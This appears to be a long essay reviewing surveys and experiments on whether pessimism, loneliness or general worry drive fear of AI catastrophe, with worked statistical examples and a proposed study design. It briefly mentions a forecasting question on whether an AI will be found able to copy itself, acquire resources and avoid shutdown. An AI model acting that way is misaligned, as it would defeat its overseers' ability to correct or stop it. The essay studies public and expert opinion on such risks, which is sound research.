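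Of about 180 people present, 89 completed surveys both before and after. They chose from seven ranges for the chance that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies continue largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, or from 50% to 70% at the midpoints. This overstates the change, because the median can only jump from one range to another. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times.

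Newcomers to the subject changed their minds most:

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers probably heard something about AI that they hadn't considered, since they are unlikely to have lost faith in humanity within about an hour. The fall among self-described experts comes from two people and may mean nothing, but none of the ten went up. An expert who has already heard the arguments has no reason to change their mind on hearing them again. That might also be why Field's passages and the forecasters' eight weeks of debate had so little effect.

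The audience had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with that title, and its estimates were already ten times the 5% median among AI researchers in a large 2023 survey. They may be unusually ready to believe the worst, in which case the event shows only that argument can persuade people already inclined to agree. Some may also have felt obliged to give a higher number after hearing the speaker, who later co-wrote the study. The study had no comparison group that heard a talk on something else, and no later survey to check whether the change lasted.

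### Probabilities, priorities and the public

Surveys of AI researchers can seem to contradict one another because they ask different questions. In the 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers answered the question on which Kestin and Soares based theirs, and their answers had a median of 5% and an average of 16.2%. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 researchers from the summer of 2024, of whom 3,718 answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%) were more common.

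O'Donovan and colleagues see this as evidence that extinction gets too much attention in public debate. They also object to asking researchers for probabilities at all, because it treats them as having special insight into the future and hides their uncertainty. But a researcher can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening.

The 3.4% is also a narrow count, because the researchers coded related worries separately: alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). An answer could have up to three codes, so the share with any of the five codes is between 4% and 12%, a small minority even at the upper limit.

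| Study | What it asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey of AI researchers | Probability | Median 5%, average 16.2% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Probability, by 2100 | Final medians of 20% (concerned) and 0.12% (sceptics) |
| Kestin and Soares | Probability, if companies are unimpeded | Median 50% before the event, 70% after |
| Kestin and Soares | Whether reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% agreed before, 96% after |
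| O’Donovan and colleagues | The respondent's main worry | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Field | Agreement with statements | 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe |

AI researchers are more hopeful about the technology than the public is. In the 2024 survey, 9% thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a separate poll. The researchers came from 92 countries, but the British ones gave broadly similar answers. A Pew Research Center study published in April 2025 also found that the 1,013 AI experts it surveyed were more optimistic than Americans in general, though both groups wanted more regulation.

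Researchers and the British public differ mostly about AI's benefits. Both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime as harms. But 36% of the public didn't think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers. In another survey that O'Donovan and colleagues describe, 40.9% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21.2% of the public.

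Many AI scientists expect both a lot of good and a lot of harm from AI, as the concerned forecasters did. This fits poorly with the idea that people see danger in AI because they are gloomy about everything, since a generally gloomy person should expect a lot of harm and little good. However, people who think AI is useless or wicked rarely make a career of it, so the scientists' answers probably exaggerate how much hope comes with expertise.

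O'Donovan and colleagues also found that researchers' views varied with whether they thought AGI inevitable. Among those who did, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

### From the cause of a fear to its truth

Even if better surveys showed that gloom makes some experts fear AI, it wouldn't follow that the fear is mistaken. Many people would still conclude that it is, and a more careful version of their argument deserves an answer.

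On that version, an expert's alarm is informative only if the expert would be less alarmed in a world where AI was safe. Experts on catastrophe may not fully meet this condition. Clancy raises the possibility that pessimists are more likely to become experts on such dangers and then receive no feedback that would correct them. Someone who predicts extinction by 2100, for example, can go a whole career without being proved wrong. Alarm may also be rewarding. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that if AI safety researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history, and that stories of doom and salvation have always given people a sense of meaning.

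The argument can be put in numbers. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and then you hear an expert sound the alarm. If the expert would do so with a probability of 80% if the danger were real and 20% if it weren't, your estimate should rise:

(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 31%

Now you learn that the expert is so gloomy that the probability is 80% either way:

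(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 10%

So the expert's alarm no longer gives you a reason to put the risk above 10%. The discovery gives you no reason to go below 10% either, because it was about the expert, not about AI. Treating it as evidence that AI is safe would be the genetic fallacy, which is judging whether a claim is true by where it came from.

The calculation also assumes that the expert's alarm is the only evidence available. Experts usually give reasons, and others can check some of them. Yampolskiy, for example, claims that formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check software, can never give complete certainty. His feelings about humanity have no bearing on whether that claim is true. The origin of a belief matters most when listeners can't judge the reasons themselves and have to decide whom to trust. Most of the public is in that position and can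 reasonably ask what might have biased an expert.

The question of whether worldview shapes experts' views on AI risk applies to optimists too. Kestin and Soares point out that people who choose a career in AI may be inclined to underestimate its dangers. Those who work for AI companies also have money and reputation at stake. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most machine-learning researchers have no confident theory of why AI will go well, only an implicit sense that things go well by default and that nothing needs to change until the evidence to the contrary is overwhelming. A contented temperament could lead someone to that sense as easily as a gloomy one could lead someone to dread, without either person learning anything about AI.

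The biases need not be equally strong. The reader who wrote about doom and salvation thought that superforecasters had little to lose by raising their estimates, whereas AI safety researchers had a great deal to lose by lowering theirs. That may be true of superforecasters, who don't build AI, but not of everyone who thinks the danger is small. Superforecasters have a record of accuracy, which is a good reason to listen to them, but it mostly covers events within two years. Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anybody can forecast technology well over many decades, so the lack of feedback affects both sides.

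Some of the disagreement is about events near enough to check. One of the study's most useful questions was whether, by 2030, METR (an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic put the probability at 1% and the median concerned participant at 25%. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between their estimated probabilities of catastrophe only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

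## Separating fear of AI from general gloom in survey data

Suppose a survey found a correlation of 0.30 between pessimism about society and fear of an AI catastrophe. Nobody seems to have published such a result, and it would not by itself show that pessimism causes the fear. Some respondents may worry more than others about everything, including society and AI. The two sets of questions may overlap, or people may agree with whatever they read. AI could also make people more pessimistic, as seemed to happen when people who read that AI would replace workers reported a greater loss of trust in democracy.

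### A general tendency to worry

People who worry about one danger usually worry about others. In October 2025 the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans how concerned they were about 16 possible harms from AI, from deepfakes and job losses to superintelligence and the suffering of AIs themselves. According to *Study Report* by Travis M., every pair of concerns correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about 50% of the variation in the answers. The second figure follows from the first, since 16 answers with an average correlation of 0.48 give a single factor that accounts for about (1 + 15 × 0.48) ÷ 16, or 51%, of the variation. The two are therefore one piece of evidence for an overall level of concern about AI, though the report treats them as two.

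Clearer Thinking asked for ratings only of AI, so the common factor could be an opinion of AI or a habit of worrying. Someone who is extremely concerned about both AI scams and superintelligence might also be extremely concerned about earthquakes.

The choice of question may affect how much of this habit a survey picks up. In *Differentiating Threat Perception, Worry, and Issue Salience*, Bomm, Bergmann and Bakker (2025) analysed 1,863 Dutch people's answers about twelve issues, including crime, inflation and climate change but not AI. Respondents said how important each problem was for the Netherlands, how worried they were about its consequences for them personally, and how threatened they felt by it. The average correlation was 0.70 between threat and worry, 0.58 between worry and importance, and 0.47 between threat and importance. The researchers conclude that feeling threatened and being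 worried are the same thing, but that finding an issue important is different.

The gap was largest for the housing shortage, presumably because homeowners can think it a serious national problem without feeling threatened by it. The gaps in the study may also partly reflect the difference between national and personal problems, since the importance question was about the country and the other two invited people to think about themselves. Clearer Thinking found a similar gap for AI, with 55% of its participants highly concerned about AI's effects on society but only 35% about its effects on their own lives.

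A pollster can probably use "worried" and "threatened" interchangeably in a question about AI, but shouldn't use "important" as a substitute for either.

Among the Dutch respondents, those on the right felt more threatened by crime and the arrival of asylum seekers, while those on the left felt more threatened by climate change and Covid-19. A score for general worry based on a few topical issues, such as climate change and Covid-19, would therefore partly measure respondents' politics.

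### How much a control removes

A researcher who has measured general worry can remove its influence with a partial correlation. Let x be pessimism, y fear of AI and z general worry, and let r_xy be the correlation between x and y. The partial correlation is:

(r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) ÷ √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

If worry were the only link between pessimism and fear of AI, the two would correlate at r_xz · r_yz. The numerator of the partial correlation formula subtracts this amount from the observed correlation, and the denominator adjusts for the variation that worry explains.

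Suppose that pessimism and fear of AI correlate at 0.30, and that each correlates at 0.50 with general worry:

(0.30 − 0.50 × 0.50) ÷ √((1 − 0.25)(1 − 0.25)) = 0.05 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.067

Pessimism accounted for 9% of the variation in fear of AI before the control, and less than 0.5% of the remaining variation after it.

That calculation assumes a perfect measure of worry. Real questionnaires also pick up noise, such as careless answers or a passing bad mood. A questionnaire's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that isn't noise, and noise multiplies correlations by the square root of the reliability. If the reliability is 0.7, the two correlations of 0.50 will appear as 0.50 × √0.7, or about 0.42, and controlling for worry will remove too little of the 0.30. The table shows how much remains in this example.

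| Reliability of the worry measure | Correlation after the control |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |

At a reliability of 0.7, more than half of the remaining correlation of 0.15 comes from worry that the questionnaire didn't measure. A larger sample won't help, because it makes the leftover correlation more statistically significant without making it smaller. With 400 people, a correlation of 0.15 is already significant at the usual threshold. A longer questionnaire helps, as does a structural equation model, which can estimate measurement error and correct for it.

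### Climate anxiety and loneliness

In a British study of young people, a statistical control removed nearly all of a correlation. For *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* (2025), Ogunbode, Player and colleagues surveyed 461 university students and 400 other people aged 18 to 25 between November 2021 and March 2022. They measured anxiety about the climate, money and health, along with loneliness, worry about Covid-19, and symptoms of anxiety and depression, but they didn't ask about AI.

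People with more climate anxiety had worse mental health in both groups. After the researchers controlled for the other sources of stress, the relationship was no longer significant in either group, and the estimates became slightly negative. Loneliness was the best predictor of poor mental health.

The published correlations suggest that loneliness does not explain the original correlation. The first row of the next table comes from the study, and the other rows give the results of applying the formula to the study's figures with one control at a time.

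| Controlling for | Climate anxiety and poor mental health: students | Other young adults |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Loneliness | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Health anxiety | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Financial anxiety | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Controlling for loneliness removes little of the correlation between climate anxiety and mental health because loneliness is only weakly related to climate anxiety (0.13 among students and 0.20 among the others). Controlling for anxiety about money and health removes much more because that anxiety is related to both, as a confounder must be. In a study of AI, controlling for a few questions about money and health might therefore remove more of the correlation between pessimism and fear than controlling for a good measure of loneliness.

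Some psychologists think people have a "finite pool of worry", so that worrying more about one threat leaves less for others. In both of the study's British groups, people who were more anxious about the climate were also more worried about money, health and Covid-19, which fits better with a general tendency to worry. But the finite pool idea is about how one person's other worries change when they gain a new one, and comparing different people at one time can't rule it out. Ogunbode and colleagues describe the evidence for it as mixed.

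### When a control removes too much

Controls can also hide a real effect. Ogunbode and colleagues point out that climate anxiety might make young people lonely if they feel that nobody shares or listens to their concern. Climate anxiety would then harm mental health partly through loneliness, and controlling for loneliness would remove part of the harm the researchers wanted to measure.

Controlling for general worry could hide an effect of pessimism on fear of AI. Suppose that pessimism about society makes people worry more in general, and that this worry makes them afraid of AI. Suppose also that pessimism correlates at 0.50 with worry and 0.30 with fear of AI, and that worry correlates at 0.60 with fear of AI. The partial correlation between pessimism and fear of AI, controlling for worry, is then (0.30 − 0.50 × 0.60) divided by a positive number, which is zero. A researcher might conclude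 that pessimism has no effect, although in this example it causes the whole 0.30 correlation by increasing worry.

The correlations between worry, pessimism and fear of AI could be exactly the same whether or not worry came first and caused the other two. To find out, a researcher needs other evidence, such as a measure of worry taken years before the person became pessimistic.

Controlling for a consequence of both attitudes is even worse, because it can create a correlation between attitudes that are unrelated. Suppose pessimism and fear of AI are uncorrelated, but both lead people to read about disasters online. If pessimism correlates with this reading at 0.30 and fear of AI at 0.50, then controlling for the reading produces a correlation of −0.18 between pessimism and fear of AI. This happens because, among people who read a lot about disasters, those who aren't pessimists are more likely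 to be reading because they fear AI. Adding every available question to a regression is therefore not a safe way to deal with confounders.

### Overlapping questions

A question about whether humanity is doomed includes doom by AI, so using the answers to explain fear of AI is partly circular. Billet and colleagues' measure of how soon people think the world will end has this problem, and the circularity can be surprisingly large.

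Suppose 10% of people expect AI to end humanity this century, 20% expect something else to end it, and the two beliefs are unrelated. Then 28% expect humanity to end this century from one cause or another. This group includes everyone who expects AI to end humanity and 20% of everyone else. Expecting humanity to end therefore correlates at 0.53 with expecting AI to end it, entirely because the belief about AI is counted in both measures.

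Adding "leaving AI aside" to the general question would reduce the correlation in this example to zero. But real respondents may find it hard to leave AI aside, especially if they expect it to start a war or help someone make a virus. A better survey would ask about each cause separately, and the researcher would add up the answers. For the same reason, a measure of declinism should leave out technology, as the measure used by Dang and colleagues mostly did.

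### People who agree with everything

Some respondents tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, which may have affected O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' results. This tendency could also make pessimism correlate with fear of AI if a survey measured them with statements like "society is getting worse" and "AI is dangerous". If the tendency accounts for 20% of the variation in each of two scales, the scales will correlate at 0.20 even when the opinions they measure are unrelated.

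Uğur and Dursun (2025), in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, report correlations that may partly reflect this tendency. They surveyed 1,151 adults in 2024 about nine kinds of reaction to AI and technology, using 63 statements rated from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". General anxiety about AI correlated at 0.609 with wanting to learn about AI. Suspicion of AI, measured with statements such as "AI is being secretly used to monitor society", correlated at 0.459 with confidence in using technology.

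The researchers suggest that anxious people are keener to learn, which is plausible, since people often read up on things that frighten them. A tendency to agree with every statement can't be the whole explanation, because it would have to account for about 61% of the variation in both scales. But it could have raised both correlations, and the study doesn't show by how much.

The published figures are also inconsistent. Wanting to learn correlates positively with anxiety, but in a regression with other predictors its coefficient is −0.17, so people who want to learn appear less anxious. The sign can change when predictors overlap heavily, but Uğur and Dursun report very little overlap. With so little, a predictor with that coefficient could correlate with anxiety at no more than about 0.23, and the reported correlation is higher. Either the correlation or part of the regression must be wrong,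 so neither is reliable evidence of how curiosity affects fear.

One scale in the study comes close to measuring fear of catastrophic AI risk. Its three items on "cybernetic revolt" include "AI may one day act against human control", and the average answer was 3.0, the midpoint. This fear correlated at 0.417 with anxiety about losing jobs to AI, so fear of job losses is a poor substitute for fear of losing control, even when the same people answer both scales in the same format.

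Researchers can limit the problem by reversing half the statements, as Stein and colleagues did in their questionnaire on attitudes to AI. Questions answered by choosing between two views or giving a number avoid it, but they have other problems.

### How 46% can become 4%

In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults, partly to check the results of a recent YouGov poll. The table compares the two polls.

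| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Concern that AI might end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov | Likelihood that AI causes extinction, with no time limit | 44% very or somewhat likely |
| Rethink Priorities | Worry in daily life about AI's negative effects | 28% a fair amount or more |
| Rethink Priorities | Likelihood that AI causes extinction within 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely |
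| Rethink Priorities | Likelihood that AI causes extinction within 10 years | 9% at least moderately likely |
| Rethink Priorities | The single most likely cause of extinction | 4% chose AI |

These results are compatible, because a person can be very concerned about AI and still think nuclear war more likely to end humanity, as 42% did. Rethink Priorities notes that "concerned" could mean that respondents think extinction is likely, think it would be terrible, or feel anxious about it. Few seem to have meant the last, given how few worried about AI day to day.

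The choice of question could even reverse the correlation with pessimism. Suppose a gloomy person rates the danger of nuclear war at 9 out of 10 and AI at 8, while a cheerful person rates them at 3 and 4. The gloomy person is more afraid of AI, but only the cheerful person will name it as the most likely cause of extinction. Making people choose one threat removes the effect of general worry, because everyone gets one vote. It also removes all information about how afraid they are, so a survey needs to ask people both to rate each threat and to choose one.

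Survey results can depend on both how a poll describes AI and which answers it offers. Rethink Priorities found that 48% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. In a Monmouth University poll a few months earlier, only 9% did. The Monmouth poll described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people think of hostile machines, and Rethink Priorities offered more gradations of good and harm. Rethink Priorities says the cause of the difference isn't clear.

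Worry about AI doesn't measure how likely people think an existential catastrophe is. In the Rethink Priorities poll, expecting AI to do more harm than good was more strongly related to worry than expecting it to cause extinction was. If a study finds that pessimists worry more about AI, the finding might therefore reflect their views on jobs or misinformation.

Checklists of feelings are harder still to interpret. When YouGov (2026) let people select every word that described their feelings about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". A sceptical person may doubt that AI works well, which is a reason to fear it less. People also differ in how many words they select.

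### An experiment with headlines

Random assignment can establish what causes what, which better survey questions can't do alone. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. The experiments tested whether warnings about extinction distract people from present harms such as bias and misinformation, much as the finite pool of worry would predict.

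The researchers randomly assigned participants to read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to read nothing. To keep the style the same, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times. Random assignment should have spread gloomy people, and people who tend to agree with any survey statement, evenly across the groups, so any difference between the groups would come from what they read.

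Reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It also raised their ratings for immediate harms by 0.18 points in the first experiment, while the rise in the third was smaller and could have been chance. Concern about immediate harms didn't consistently fall. The rises are weak evidence that alarm about one danger from AI spreads to others, as one would expect from the strong correlations in the Clearer Thinking survey.

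After the first experiment, the researchers realised that "capability" mixed up how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter. They therefore asked about likelihood and impact separately in the second experiment, and repeated all three measures in the third. Participants in the third thought existential risks less likely than immediate ones but rated their impact similarly, a pattern that a single question about "risk" would not have shown.

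The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all were false, three or four would be expected to pass the usual significance test by chance, so the researchers adjusted their results. In the second experiment, headlines about extinction seemed to make immediate harms look less serious, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After the adjustment, this result fell just short of significance, and the effect did not appear in the third experiment.

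Hoes says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically reduce attention to present problems. This conclusion is about individual readers who had just read a few headlines. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts it as evidence that such discussion doesn't distract individuals, but notes that it leaves open whether talk of extinction affects funding and regulation.

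The experiments provide little evidence about cultural pessimism, because Hoes and Gilardi varied what people read about AI, not what they thought of society. Their design would suit the question very well if the headlines were about social decline and the outcome was fear of AI. Dang and colleagues ran a small study of this kind using a writing task, with about 100 people in each group and support for AI research as the outcome.

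### A study that could settle the question

A decisive study would use separate scales for declinism, misanthropy, loneliness and the value people place on human survival. Half the statements in each scale would be reverse-worded, and none would mention technology. The study would also measure techno-scepticism and general worry, using a long questionnaire for general worry to reduce measurement error. Respondents would then estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is by a particular year and how bad it would be, and say how worried they are and what priority governments should give the risk.

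It would then ask the same questions about threats that have little to do with AI. Earthquakes suit most of the questions because hardly anyone holds political views about them, and asteroids suit the one about extinction. The pattern across threats would say more than any one correlation:

| What pessimists fear more than other people do | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| AI, nuclear war and earthquakes, about equally | General worry |
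| AI and nuclear war, but not earthquakes | A low opinion of how people behave |
| AI and other new technologies, but not war or earthquakes | Techno-scepticism |
| AI alone | Something particular to AI, such as news coverage |

The researchers would have to survey the same people several times to find out which attitude comes first. If pessimism leads to fear, people who become gloomier about society between the first and second surveys should become more afraid of AI by the third, while their fear of earthquakes stays about the same. If fear of AI leads to pessimism, the rise in fear should come first. Events such as losing a job could change both attitudes, so the surveys should ask about them too.

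Repeating questions about AI is practical, as the Annenberg Public Policy Center did when it asked 1,330 American adults a set of core questions in February and March 2026 and asked 1,320 the same questions in June and July. If many of the same people took part both times, adding a few questions about society would make the survey a good start on separating fear of AI from general gloom.

The sample has to be large enough for weak relationships. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. For a correlation of 0.10, this takes about ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ 0.1003)² + 3, or 783 people. (The 1.96 comes from the significance level, the 0.84 from the 80%, and 0.1003 is the correlation after a standard transformation.) Some of the other comparisons need more:

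| Aim | People needed |
|---|---|
| Detect a correlation of 0.10 | 783 |
| Detect the 0.067 left after controlling for worry | About 1,765 |
| Tell a correlation of 0.30 with fear of AI from one of 0.20 with fear of earthquakes, in the same people | About 870 |
| Make the same comparison with a separate group for each threat | About 2,760 |
| Detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups in an experiment | About 790 |

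The third row assumes that the two fears correlate at 0.40. Billet and colleagues asked each person about only one threat. Asking everyone about every threat is far more efficient, but it makes the questionnaire longer and may lead people to adjust one rating to fit another.

Participants also drop out. In Folk and Dunn's year-long study of chatbots and loneliness, only 46% completed all four surveys. At that rate, researchers who want 783 people at the end would need to start with about 1,700, and more if the people who leave are unusually lonely or pessimistic.

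Finally, the study should include an experiment. Participants could read about social decline, something sad but unrelated to decline, or a neutral subject, and then rate how much they fear AI and earthquakes. If reading about decline raised fear of AI more than the sad text did, but didn't change fear of earthquakes, that would be good evidence that pessimism can make AI look more dangerous. But a short text can't reproduce a lifelong outlook, so finding no effect would be less informative.

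### What the Chapman fear survey could test

Researchers could start with existing data. Chapman University, where Kotkin works, has run an annual survey of Americans' fears since 2014. *Survey of American Fears Methods Report 2025* (Rapoport, Kline and Enterline, 2025) describes the latest version for which a full questionnaire is available, which 1,015 adults took in March and April 2025. They rated their fear of dozens of things on the same four-point scale and answered three questions about how often they lacked companionship, felt left out or felt isolated.

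In Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears 2025* (2025), 49.2% of respondents were afraid or very afraid of AI replacing people in the workforce, compared with 33.0% for a devastating earthquake and 25.9% for technology they didn't understand. The AI figure was 46.8% in *The Complete List of Fears 2024* (2024), and the difference is small enough to be chance. Respondents' individual answers could show whether lonely people are more afraid of AI, which these percentages can't.

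An analyst would first compare how strongly loneliness correlates with fear of AI replacing workers and with fear of natural disasters. If the two correlations were about equal, lonely people would probably just be more fearful in general. Fear of earthquakes is more reasonable in California than in Florida, so it would be better to average the answers on earthquakes, hurricanes, tornadoes, floods and blizzards, and perhaps sharks, needles and flying. An average would also be more reliable than a single item, so controlling for it would remove more of the general worry. Because all these questions have the same answer options, the control would also account for people who tick "very afraid" for everything.

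The analyst could also control for fear of unfamiliar technology and fear of unemployment, reporting the results with and without each. Lonely people, for example, may be out of work more often, which would give them a reason to fear being replaced by AI. But loneliness might also make people afraid of unemployment, in which case controlling for that fear would remove part of loneliness's effect on fear of AI.

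The sample is nearly big enough to reliably detect a correlation of 0.10. Rapoport and colleagues weighted the answers to match the American population, which made the results about as precise as those from an unweighted sample of 750. That gives roughly a 78% chance of detecting a correlation of that size, and a weaker one could easily be missed.

The sociologist Paul McClure analyzed the 2015 survey in this way, as Baylor University's *People Afraid of Robots Are Much More Likely to Fear Losing Their Jobs and Suffer Anxiety* describes. That survey also asked about symptoms such as restlessness and feelings of dread, so it could provide a more direct control for anxiety, but it took place seven years before ChatGPT's release.

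Chapman's survey can't test the main claim because it has no questions about whether society is getting worse, whether people are basically bad or whether AI might cause extinction. It does cover fear of strangers, but that is not the same as misanthropy. At best, the data could show whether loneliness is related to fear of AI taking jobs, and Uğur and Dursun's results suggest that this fear is only moderately related to fear of losing control.

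The 2024 wave of the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, may help show whether misanthropic people worry more about AI. *Factors Shaping Public Perception of the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2026) reports that 1,536 respondents answered a question about worry over AI. The survey has traditionally also asked whether most people can be trusted, try to be fair and try to be helpful. Too few respondents may have answered both sets of questions to allow a comparison, because the survey gives different questions to different subsets of people. Missing answers to other questions had already cut the employment study's sample to 1,074.
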